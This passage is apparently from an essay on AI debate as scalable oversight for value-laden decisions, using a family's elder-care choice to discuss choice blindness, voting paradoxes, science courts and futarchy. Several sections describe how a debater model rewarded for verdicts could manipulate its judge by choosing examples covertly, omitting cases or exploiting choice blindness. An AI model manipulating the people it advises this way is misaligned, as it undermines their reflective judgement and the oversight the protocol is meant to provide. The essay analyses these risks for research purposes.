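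Many of the historical examples also involve factual corrections. According to Kumar and Campbell's theory, consistency reasoning leads to progress when people acquire more accurate beliefs, for example that women can excel in high-status roles. Such a discovery shows that a supposed difference between two groups isn't real, which gives people a reason to revise one judgement and keep the other. The daughter already has the relevant facts, so these examples give less support to a debater who tells her which of her rules to abandon.

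The choice of comparison also matters. Marius asked his mother to imagine him in Jan's place. Someone else could have asked her to imagine him as the child of another family, with parents who were risking his life to hide a stranger. That comparison is also fair, but it favours giving Jan up.

### Socratic advisers

An AI adviser could look for inconsistencies without defending either plan. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose a system that asks questions and leaves the user to reach the conclusion. The user answers first, and the system then checks the answer for false factual premises, unclear concepts and faulty logic. It can also mention how the answer differs from common sense, or warn the user that she has slept badly. It might ask the daughter what she means by "serious" and whether she would apply the same rule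 to her aunt.

An early program that Lara and Deckers discuss dealt with a very similar conflict. Dax Cowart was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the painful treatment others had imposed on him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. At intervals, the program asked them whether others should respect his wish to die, then offered information that might make them reconsider. A similar program could show a daughter how each of her rules would affect the people involved before she gave one up.

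Lara and Deckers want the system to avoid favouring any ethical theory, but one of their recommendations makes this difficult. Suppose a user justifies one action by saying it makes everyone happier, and another by saying it respects a person regardless of the effect on happiness. Lara and Deckers want the system to ask the user for a "meta-criterion" that brings the two reasons together. But somebody can care about both happiness and respect without believing that either is a version of some deeper value. Asking for a single ultimate criterion therefore favours theories that have one. Lara and Deckers themselves note that a person who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error.

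Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that moral enhancement technology should improve people's ability to decide reflectively rather than directly influence their behaviour. A debater rewarded only for the verdict gains nothing by helping the daughter reason well if she then chooses the other plan, so it may choose questions whose answers favour its side.

### Money pumps

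A stronger reason to remove some inconsistencies is that they can cost a person money. Suppose the daughter has three preferences:

- She prefers the facility to her father living at home alone, because he would be safer.
- She prefers a live-in carer to the facility, because he would keep his own kitchen.
- She prefers him living alone to a live-in carer, because he hates having strangers in the house.

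Suppose also that she would pay £200 each time to switch to a plan she prefers. An executor that offered her two plans at a time could move her father from home alone to the facility, then to home with a live-in carer, and then back to home alone. She would have paid £600 to end up where she started. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that rational preferences should not form a cycle. The student who priced his bets inconsistently could be exploited in a similar way.

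A debater who warned the daughter about the cycle would help her, but the money pump does not show which preference she should change. Reversing the first would make living alone her favourite plan, reversing the second would make it the facility, and reversing the third would make it the live-in carer. She could also keep all three preferences and refuse a swap when she saw where the series was leading, but then she would be declining to act on one of them.

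Her rules about his wish and about risk conflict, but they need not give her cyclic preferences. She may think that home and the facility are each wrong in some way without being willing to pay for one swap after another. She could keep both rules, choose home and regret the risk. The money pump is a good argument against acting on cyclic preferences, but it gives her little reason to give up either rule.

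### Choice blindness

If the daughter gives up a rule and explains why, experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on whether her explanation shows that she never held the rule very firmly. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the picture of the face they had rejected. People failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

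Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked everyone to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings, but two of the three now had the opposite meaning. The original statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when people turned the page, exposing the reversed versions underneath.

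People corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts without knowing the original answers, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

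Participants missed reversals of strongly held opinions too. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the scale. People with extreme views noticed more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others. Some participants may have noticed a change and kept quiet to avoid awkwardness, though Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy and questioned everyone afterwards.

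A debater could exploit the same weakness by misquoting the daughter to herself, though an opponent with a transcript can easily expose this. It is harder to guard against her ability to justify whichever rule she has just been led to adopt. If Alice persuades her to give up the rule about risk, she may explain convincingly that her father's freedom always mattered most to her. If Bob had won, she might have explained just as convincingly that her father's safety did. Her preferences may also shift to match her explanation. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people have shown an increased preference for an option swapped in for the one they chose, seconds after receiving it.

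These results do not show that the daughter has no values, since people noticed nearly half of the reversals. Hall and colleagues consider whether an attitude is real only if a person would notice its reversal, but they are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no articulated views on prominent moral issues. They suggest the results may partly reflect openness to other views, which might be reasonable on complex questions. But a debater could still exploit that openness.

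### Conflict without a mistake

Some philosophers deny that a conflict between values shows that anything has gone wrong. Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine goods, such as liberty and equality, can conflict, and that people sometimes have to give up some of one for another. Bernard Williams contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. A person who learns that one of two conflicting beliefs is false has no reason to hold on to any part of it, but if she has to break one of two obligations, the broken one may still have a claim on her, and she may rightly feel regret or try to make amends.

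On this view, the daughter can keep her father at home and still believe that he should not live with an avoidable risk. That belief gives her a reason to fit rails and phone him every morning. Suppose Alice instead persuades her that the risk no longer matters because he has accepted it. An executor that learns from this verdict might conclude that the rails are unnecessary. Her father would then be less safe in the home he had chosen, even though her values had become more consistent.

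Such conflicts may be common. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, considers the possibility that ordinary morality is inconsistent, contrary to what biomedical ethicists often assume. If it is, a skilled debater could find contradictions in almost anyone's moral views, and finding one would show little about that particular person. Brand Ballard suggests that reaching reflective equilibrium may require more revision of ordinary morality than biomedical ethicists admit.

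Berlin and Williams's view does not excuse every inconsistency. If the daughter refuses to let her brother decide for their father but insists on doing so herself, she may simply be favouring herself. An opponent who points this out gives her a good reason to reconsider.

### When the argument becomes manipulation

Suppose Alice tells the daughter, "You can't follow both rules. You let your father decide about an operation that was more dangerous than staying at home, so I think you should give up the rule about risk." Alice's statements about the rules and the operation are true, and she openly recommends an answer. But she doesn't mention the car keys, and she chose the operation because she predicted it would sway this daughter most.

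Philosophers disagree about whether pointing out inconsistencies in someone's values is manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reviews several definitions, including three common accounts identified by Robert Noggle and one by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. Cass Sunstein has proposed another, based on how far an influence engages a person's capacity for reflection.

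| Account | When influence is manipulative | Alice's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, from Noggle's survey | When it pressures someone into doing what the manipulator wants | Only if she makes the daughter feel foolish for hesitating |
| Bypassing reason, from Noggle's survey | When it avoids the person's rational deliberation | Probably not, since it asks her to compare two decisions |
| Trickery, from Noggle's survey | When it leads the person into a mistake | Yes, if she comes to think that her past decisions all favour home |
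| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | When it intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in decision-making | Arguably, since the selection is hidden and exploits her dislike of inconsistency |
| Sunstein | When it does not sufficiently engage reflection and deliberation | Probably not, unless she has no time to think |

The accounts differ partly because Alice's reasoning is open but her selection of evidence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes reasons a person can consciously evaluate from influence that often works covertly, and Alice's argument uses both. The daughter can judge whether the operation resembles her present choice, but she cannot account for an omission she does not know about.

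Carroll and colleagues examine four features of manipulation by AI systems (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without settling on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training, as it does for any debater trained to win verdicts. It has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers could look for intent by keeping Alice on the same side and changing the judge. If she brought up an operation with one judge and a beloved garden with another, each time choosing what would move that judge most, she would be adapting her argument to preserve her influence.

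Harm is the hardest of these features to assess in the daughter's case. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to Alice's argument, a researcher would have to know which plan was better for the daughter, which is what the debate was supposed to settle. It would be simpler to count any change from her original view as harm, but that would include changes that came from learning something.

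### Tests of the process

A developer can examine how Alice led the daughter to her conclusion even if they haven't settled on a definition of manipulation and don't know which plan is better.

One test is whether the daughter saw all her options. When three statements conflict only if taken together, giving up any one of them removes the conflict, which gives her three basic options. She should also know that she can add an exception to a rule, or keep both rules and accept that any plan will leave something to regret. If Alice claims that consistency requires choosing home, Bob can refute her by describing another consistent option. But neither debater gains much by suggesting that the daughter keep both rules, so the debate procedure should show her the full list before either side recommends anything.

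Another test is whether the debaters disclosed how they selected their examples. Suppose the daughter has made 12 relevant decisions, following her father's wishes in seven and putting his safety first in five. If Alice mentions only three of the seven, the daughter will seem to have always followed his wishes. Bob can give counterexamples if he has the same information, but he might choose them just as selectively. It would be fairer to show the daughter all 12 decisions, or a random sample if there are too many, and let each debater argue about which ones resemble the present case.

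The developer could also ask the daughter afterwards whether she endorses the process as well as the verdict, since she might be glad she chose home and still resent how Alice persuaded her. She can answer properly only if she knows what happened. Hall and colleagues showed their participants the hidden slip of paper before asking whether they had suspected anything. A developer could similarly show the daughter the examples Alice left out and explain why Alice chose the others. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them can encourage them to say yes, so researchers should put the same questions to people who heard a debate without selective examples.

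Finally, the daughter should be able to reverse her change of mind. The system could record her commitments in her own words before the debate, then show them to her a few weeks later without any arguments. If she had given up the rule about risk, she could restore it and reconsider the plan. The test would fail if Alice had told her that changing her mind again would prove her irrational, or if the family had already sold the house. The record should also include why she accepted each rule, because she may see no point in restoring a rule if she has forgotten her reasons for it.

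## When the judges disagree with one another

The daughter's brother and sister, who also care where their father lives, could judge the debate with her, or a developer could recruit strangers to judge it. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help with factual questions. On a value-laden tradeoff, the vote shows which plan more of the judges prefer, which may be worth knowing but does not correct anyone's mistake.

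### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the reason in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, and it makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half.
- Independence: learning that one member is right does not change the probability that another is.

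Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

Suppose eleven judges must decide whether any local provider offers help at night, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that a particular six are right and the other five wrong is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, and there are 462 ways to choose the six, so exactly six are right about 22 per cent of the time. Adding the chances that exactly seven to eleven are right brings the total to about 75 per cent. If each judge has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time.

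| Chance that one judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Whether a majority vote reduces belief bias depends on whether the judges share the bias. If they are biased in different directions, most of them may still be right, in which case the vote will improve on any one of them. If most people share a false belief, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that majority votes can amplify weakly bad judgements as well as weakly good ones.

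Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret votes are still correlated if the voters saw the same evidence, and judges of a debate all hear the same arguments. Suppose three debates in four are clear, and each judge is right about them with probability 0.7, while the fourth is misleading, and each judge is right about it with probability 0.3. The average judge is still right 60 per cent of the time. But a panel of eleven is now right about 71 per cent of the time, and no panel, however large, can do better than 75 per cent, because a big panel nearly always gets the misleading debates wrong. Debaters who train against a panel also have an incentive to find arguments that mislead most of its members.

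### What the vote measures when nobody can be wrong

All of these figures are probabilities of being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If eleven people vote on whether a front door is worth one more fall a year, and there is no correct answer, *p* is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

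The arithmetic still shows how reliably a panel reflects the majority preference of the population it is drawn from. If 60 per cent of that population prefers home, a random panel of eleven will choose home about 75 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. But if the developer had recruited from a population where 60 per cent preferred the facility, the larger panel would have chosen the facility just as reliably.

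Irving and colleagues suggest giving better judges more weight, and identifying them partly by comparing each judge with the majority. This is reasonable for factual questions if the majority is usually right, but troubling for questions of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that, with independent votes, the most accurate rule for choosing between two answers gives more reliable judges more weight, and gives a judge negative weight if she is wrong more often than right. In the decision about the father's care, such a rule could count the brother's vote against the option he prefers, only because his priorities are unusual.

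Defenders of the theorem can partly answer this objection, because the theorem does not require moral truths independent of what anybody thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that people have constructed is enough, provided it exists before the vote. If the family agreed years ago that their father's comfort would come first, his children could be right or wrong about which plan the agreement supports. The wording of the question also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to invite a judgement that could be false. They also discuss the view that each voter may be mistaken about her own true preference, so a large vote could track what most people really want. That view fits the cyclist who has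 forgotten how much she hates hills, but a person whose preference has not yet formed has nothing to be mistaken about.

### Three children and three plans

With three plans, the family may not even have a majority preference. Their father could have visiting carers at home, have a live-in carer, or move to the facility. The daughter puts his independence first, and she would choose the facility over a live-in carer because he hates having a stranger in the house. Her brother wants as much supervision as possible. Her sister wants him to stay in his own home, preferably with somebody always there.

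| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Visiting carers | Facility | Live-in carer |
| Brother | Facility | Live-in carer | Visiting carers |
| Sister | Live-in carer | Visiting carers | Facility |

Each of them ranks the options consistently, but by two votes to one, the family prefers visiting carers to the facility, the facility to a live-in carer, and a live-in carer to visiting carers. Condorcet discovered this pattern too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cycle in which no option beats or ties with every other.

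If an executor holds debates between two plans at a time, and the winner of the first debate meets the remaining plan, the schedule determines where the father lives:

| First debate | Winner | Second debate | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting carers against facility | Visiting carers | Against live-in carer | Live-in carer |
| Facility against live-in carer | Facility | Against visiting carers | Visiting carers |
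| Live-in carer against visiting carers | Live-in carer | Against facility | Facility |

The plan left out of the first debate always wins. An executor that knew the three rankings could therefore make any plan win by choosing the order of the debates, even if every debater were honest.

The cycle also undermines the two-round vacation debate, in which Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. Bob can beat any opening when this family judges, by naming the plan that defeats it. If both debaters had to name a plan at the same time, they would be playing rock, paper, scissors. The only equilibrium is to pick each plan a third of the time, so a system that learned to play perfectly would recommend a plan at random.

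Cycles may be uncommon. If each of three people is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle arises in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent. Real families usually have more in common than people whose rankings are random. The economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if they all place the options along the same line and each likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The brother and sister could both be ranking the plans by how much supervision they provide, with the live-in carer in the middle. The daughter breaks the pattern by liking the middle option least, because she has a separate concern, her father's privacy. People are most likely to have separate concerns when the tradeoff is between different goods.

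### How splitting a question can reverse the verdict

A panel's majority verdicts can also conflict over a single plan. In *Judgment aggregation*, List (2012) recounts a case that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a duty not to do a certain act and he did it. One judge accepts both points. Another thinks he had the duty but did not do the act, and the third thinks he did the act but had no such duty. A majority accepts each point, yet a majority also finds him not liable.

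The father's children could disagree in the same way about whether he should stay at home with visiting carers. They all accept that he should stay if and only if the risk is acceptable and the burden on the family is fair.

| | Is the risk acceptable? | Is the burden fair? | Should he stay with visiting carers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brother | No | Yes | No |
| Sister | Yes | No | No |
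| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The plan loses by two to one if the family votes on it directly. But a majority accepts each of the two conditions, and everybody agrees that the plan should go ahead if both are met, so the plan wins if the family votes on the conditions instead. The two results can differ even more. When a plan has to meet five conditions and each of five judges rejects a different one, every condition passes by four votes to one, although all five judges reject the plan.

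Kornhauser and Sager's puzzle, the doctrinal paradox, is that the two ways of voting can give opposite results. Christian List and Philip Pettit drew attention to a more general problem, the discursive dilemma, in which a majority accepts a set of statements that cannot all be true. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, emphatically separates the two. The dilemma can arise without an agreed rule that divides a question into conditions and a conclusion. List explains that it can occur whenever three or more of the statements under discussion, or their denials, conflict as a set but become consistent if any one is dropped. The daughter's three commitments about her father's wish, the risk and what he wants form such a set. If each of the three children gave up a different commitment, each child would be consistent, but the family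 would still accept all three commitments by majority vote.

Both problems affect protocols that break up a question and have people judge only a small part of it. Suppose Alice defends visiting carers and splits her claim into the two conditions. Whichever condition Bob challenges, the panel will support Alice by two votes to one. If the panel had heard the same arguments and voted on the plan, Bob would have won. A developer who trains one model on many people's answers to subquestions could produce a similar effect without a panel. The model might learn the majority's answer to each subquestion and combine those answers into a conclusion that few of those people would accept.

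For factual questions, voting on each condition separately may be the better method. If both conditions are true, and each of three judges independently has a 0.7 chance of being right about each, voting on the conditions gives the correct conclusion about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If one condition is false, voting on the conclusion does slightly better, at 89 per cent compared with 83 per cent. A researcher with an answer key could test which method works better for a given kind of question. No such test can show whether the children should vote on the conditions or on the plan, because they disagree partly about whether a burden is "fair".

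A cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem entirely. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that, once the agenda contains two separate claims and a compound such as "both are true", no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It always returns a complete and consistent set of answers.
- It settles each claim by looking only at people's views on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
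- It gives everyone equal weight.

The family has three options, each with a drawback. If they let their votes on the conditions decide the conclusion, they will sometimes adopt a plan that most of them reject. If they require unanimity, they will leave many claims undecided. They could also let one person decide, perhaps their father, since it is his life, but then the others would have no vote.

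### What happened when juries put a price on outrage

American juries face a related problem when they set punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, not to cover the victim's losses. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 jury-eligible people in Texas to assess personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some rated how severe the punishment should be, and others named a sum in dollars. The researchers formed simulated juries of twelve by drawing responses at random. Two such juries agreed closely on which cases deserved more punishment, with a correlation of about 0.89, but much less on dollar awards, where the correlation was about 0.42.

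People largely agreed on which conduct was worse but had no shared way of converting that judgment into money. The father's children may likewise agree that a broken hip is much worse than a bruise, and that losing a kitchen is worse than losing a garden shed, yet disagree widely about how many bruises would be as bad as losing a kitchen. A panel's rankings of similar harms are therefore better evidence of a common view than the exchange rates it produces between different goods.

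Discussion did not solve the problem. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), the same three researchers organised about 3,000 people into more than 500 mock juries of six. After discussion, a jury's award was usually higher than its median member had favoured beforehand, and in 27 per cent of the juries it was at least as high as the highest sum any member had named beforehand. When juries rated how severely to punish, those that leaned towards harshness became harsher, and those that leaned towards leniency became more lenient. The researchers suggested that arguments for a larger award may be easier to make. There was no correct sum, so the final awards cannot be called too high, but deliberation clearly did more than average what people already thought. A panel that discusses a debate before voting could shift in the same way.

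### An AI mediator

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find a position their members could accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain with more than 5,000 people, mostly in small groups discussing public policy. Each person wrote down an opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided on the issues afterwards.

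The system used a language model from 2022, far weaker than current ones. Civic projects have since used AI on a larger scale, though in a different role. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in a project where they could propose ideas for the area's future and vote on one another's proposals. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The participants were volunteers, so the result was not a representative poll.

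Unlike a debater, a mediator succeeds when people on both sides endorse the same statement. Mediation may suit a divided family better than a contest with one winner. But people can endorse a statement because it avoids the hard decision. All three children might endorse a statement that their father's safety and dignity both matter, and the executor would still not know whether to accept the place at the facility. Agreement also doesn't make a statement accurate, since the children could all be wrong about what carers cost.

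### Fair procedure

One response is to give people who disagree about values a fair way to decide, rather than expect a panel to find the correct answer. On this procedural view, the outcome deserves acceptance because of how they reached it. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave the view a precise form that doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when a voter changes her vote, even breaking a tie in favour of the option she moves toward.

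May's conditions suit a club choosing where to hold its dinner better than they suit the father's case. Treating all voters alike would give his children three votes to his one about his own home. Treating both options alike ignores that a move may be hard to reverse. Groups sometimes have good reason to favour one option in advance, as courts do when they presume innocence. This family could decide that their father stays at home unless all three children and his doctor think otherwise. Choosing between these procedures is a value judgement, though people can often agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour.

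Even if the final choice is left to a fair procedure, debate can help first, because disagreements about values are often partly disagreements about facts. The brother may have ranked visiting carers last only because he believed that nobody would come at night. If he learns from a debate that one agency will send someone, he might still put the facility first but now prefer visiting carers to a live-in stranger. Visiting carers would then beat each of the other plans by two votes to one, whatever the order of the debates. This would remove the cycle without anyone having to change what they care about.

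A new fact could also have created a cycle where there was none, so better information does not guarantee an easier vote. But the children would at least understand the plans they were voting on. If they still disagree and no plan is reasonable on every view, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that an AI system hand the question back to people for further deliberation.

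## Separating the factual part of a dispute from the value part

The brother who thought that nobody would come at night was wrong about a fact, and a debate could correct him without changing his priorities. One option, then, is to let debates settle the facts and leave the values to people. Some researchers aim only to settle the facts. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about work at New York University and Anthropic, looks for a reliable way to answer "factual questions that no human could otherwise answer", such as which molecules might treat a new disease.

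Bowman's version of debate depends on limiting it to factual questions. Judges practise on questions whose answers the researchers know, and are then told whether they were right. Debaters have to back their claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code that she can run. If neither side has made a complete case, the judge reports 50 per cent confidence, however much better one debater performed. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way, as long as the confident verdicts are correct. Researchers couldn't train a judge this way to weigh competing values, because they would have no correct answers to give her.

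### A break-even weight

A simple calculation shows what the facts can contribute to the daughter's decision. Suppose someone scores both plans from 0 to 10:

| | Independence | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 8 | 4 |
| Facility | 3 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight on independence and 1 − *w* the weight on safety. Home scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*, and the facility scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*. Home scores higher if 4 + 4*w* > 9 − 6*w*, which means *w* > 0.5.

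Suppose Alice, who argues for home, shows that a local agency answers alarms at night, and everyone agrees that this raises home's safety score to 5. Home then scores higher than the facility if 5 + 3*w* is greater than 9 − 6*w*, so the threshold falls to 4/9, or about 0.44. A daughter who gives independence 47 per cent of the weight would switch from the facility to home, even though her priorities haven't changed.

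In general, if the facility leads by *S* points on safety and home leads by *I* points on independence, the threshold is *S*/(*S* + *I*).

| What the debaters establish | Home's safety score | Home wins if independence gets more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will come at night | 2 | 58% of the weight |
| Nothing new | 4 | 50% |
| An agency answers alarms at night | 5 | 44% |
| The agency comes, and rails would prevent many falls | 6 | 38% |
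| Home is as safe as the facility | 9 | 0% |

A debate can establish the threshold, which is the weight on independence above which home is the better choice, but the daughter has to decide how much weight independence deserves. A range may be enough. If she puts the weight between 40 and 60 per cent, a threshold of 38 per cent favours home across her whole range, while a threshold of 44 per cent leaves her undecided. If the threshold is still within her range when the debaters have no more facts to offer, the choice is close and small errors can reverse it.

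The scores themselves depend partly on value judgments. Debaters can establish that her father would cook his own meals at home and choose his own bedtime, but not that this deserves an 8. "Independence" could mean making his own decisions, or it could mean managing without help. By the second standard, he may do almost as well in the facility, where level floors and handrails would let him walk and dress alone. If the independence scores become 6 for home and 5 for the facility, and the safety scores stay at 4 and 9, the threshold rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Redefining independence moves the threshold much further than the discovery of help at night did. The meaning of the weight also changes, because the daughter now has to say how much managing without help matters.

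Even the length of a scale affects the result. If someone halves both original safety scores, the threshold falls to a third, though neither plan has changed, so a weight has no meaning until someone says what a point stands for. The daughter could avoid points and ask directly whether his kitchen and front door are worth one more fall a year, but that is the question z₁, with all its wording problems.

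### The science court

Governments have considered a similar division of labour. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific judgement, which journalists later named the science court. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he was concerned with "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political questions. He wanted to separate the scientific part from the rest, keep the judges distinct from the advocates, and publish the results. He later added cross-examination to the proposal.

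The sociologist Allan Mazur arrived at much the same idea independently. In his early proposal, which he quotes in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), scientific judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation might cause a certain number of cancers in a population, but they would have no special authority to decide how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, likewise says that the court would not recommend any public action and that elected bodies would use its findings to make policy.

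In 1976 a task force under President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure for a science court. Each side would submit a list of factual statements, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. Accepted statements would go straight into the court's report. Scientists from neighbouring fields would hear arguments about the challenged ones and either rule on them or say that nobody yet had grounds for a ruling. About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. Ford had lost the election by then, and the new administration did not pursue the plan.

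No full-scale trial took place, but there were a few smaller attempts. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, from November 1978, reports that the US Department of Energy used a similar procedure to assess 11 designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for its weaknesses, and a panel gave it three scores. The organiser was generally pleased, and observed that some critics accepted an advocate's position when the evidence was convincing. In a zero-sum debate, a critic who did this would lose. One of the three scores was for how desirable the reactor would be, so even this technical exercise included a value judgment.

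In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court on the health and safety risks of a high-voltage line that two electric utilities wanted to run across 172 miles of the state, much of it farmland. The farmers wanted the court to consider also whether the state needed the line, where else it could go, and whether the utilities should be able to take their land. They also wanted the governor to be the judge. He refused, and the court never met. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesting farmers and concluded that they mainly objected to sacrificing their land without their consent, and that health had never been their main concern. The governor's assistant disagreed, and Casper was hardly neutral, since he ran for office on the issue. But if he and Wellstone were right, the court could have answered every health and safety question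 correctly without addressing the farmers' main objection.

A debate about the father's falls could go wrong in the same way. It might produce excellent estimates of his risk of falling in each place but fail to address his main objection, which could be that his children are deciding for him.

### Whether the separation worked

Casper argued more generally that choosing which factual questions matter is itself a political judgement. He also thought that separating the facts would be undesirable even if possible, because they become important only in light of other considerations. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk agrees that people cannot debate the science apart from the policy it will serve. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she describes a revised court in which scientists argue for opposing policies, such as a strict or a looser lockdown, and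 question one another about their evidence. A jury of randomly chosen citizens, who bring their own political beliefs, then picks one of the two policies. The jury would therefore make the value judgement as well as hear the facts, as the daughter would if she judged a debate between home and the facility.

Mazur calls the objection a red herring. In several small university trials, participants never had serious trouble separating questions of fact from questions of policy. They could ask whether chemicals leaking from a dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had made the neighbours ill without deciding what anyone should do for them. Mazur accepts that all discussion involves values to some degree. He wants to remove only those that lead supporters of different policies to assert different facts. Values that everyone in the dispute shares can stay, because they cause no practical problem.

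Mazur's evidence is limited. He had helped design the science court, and he refereed a trial about electromagnetic fields from power lines but stopped it once the scientists had produced a suitable list of disputed claims. The trial does show that opponents can write such a list. The side warning of a hazard submitted its claims, the other side called them vague and untestable, and the revised version largely satisfied both. The scientists had testified at the same hearings for years without communicating directly, and they disagreed about less than they had thought.

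Mazur and Casper can both be right, because people can often answer a precise question without agreeing on policy, but the choice of question may still favour one side. This is a reason to let the daughter, her father and his other children add to the list of questions before the debaters start.

In Mazur's trials, nobody could have resolved the few remaining disagreements with existing knowledge, usually because suitable data were missing. He concluded that the court could do without judges, since a referee who helped the two sides list what they agreed and disagreed about would produce most of the benefit. AI debaters might produce a good list too, but their agreement could be weaker evidence than agreement between two scientists who distrust each other. Such scientists have usually learnt their subject separately, while two copies of one model may share a mistake. After Bowman's talk,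 an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong. Bowman answered that the judge must verify the evidence and the logic herself, which would make reliable debates long and expensive.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more ambitious separation, called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Voters or their representatives would agree on a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on what that measure would be if the government adopted a policy, and on what it would be if the government did not. The government would adopt the policy if market prices implied higher welfare with it than without it. Bets on the option not chosen would be refunded.

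Traders who predict badly lose money, so they have an incentive to be accurate even when they dislike the result. Futarchy also settles the values first. In the daughter's case, this would mean fixing *w* before anyone told her the threshold, which would make it harder for her or a debater to choose a weight that suited a favourite plan.

But a daughter who hasn't settled on a weight has nothing to put into the formula. Futarchy would require her to define success at the start, when she knows even less about the plans than she would after a debate. A fixed measure also can't include what she learns along the way, such as that her father's friends visit only because they live on his street. And bets need an observable outcome. Traders can count falls, but to bet on her father's independence, they would have to agree in advance on how to measure it.

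### How strong the evidence must be

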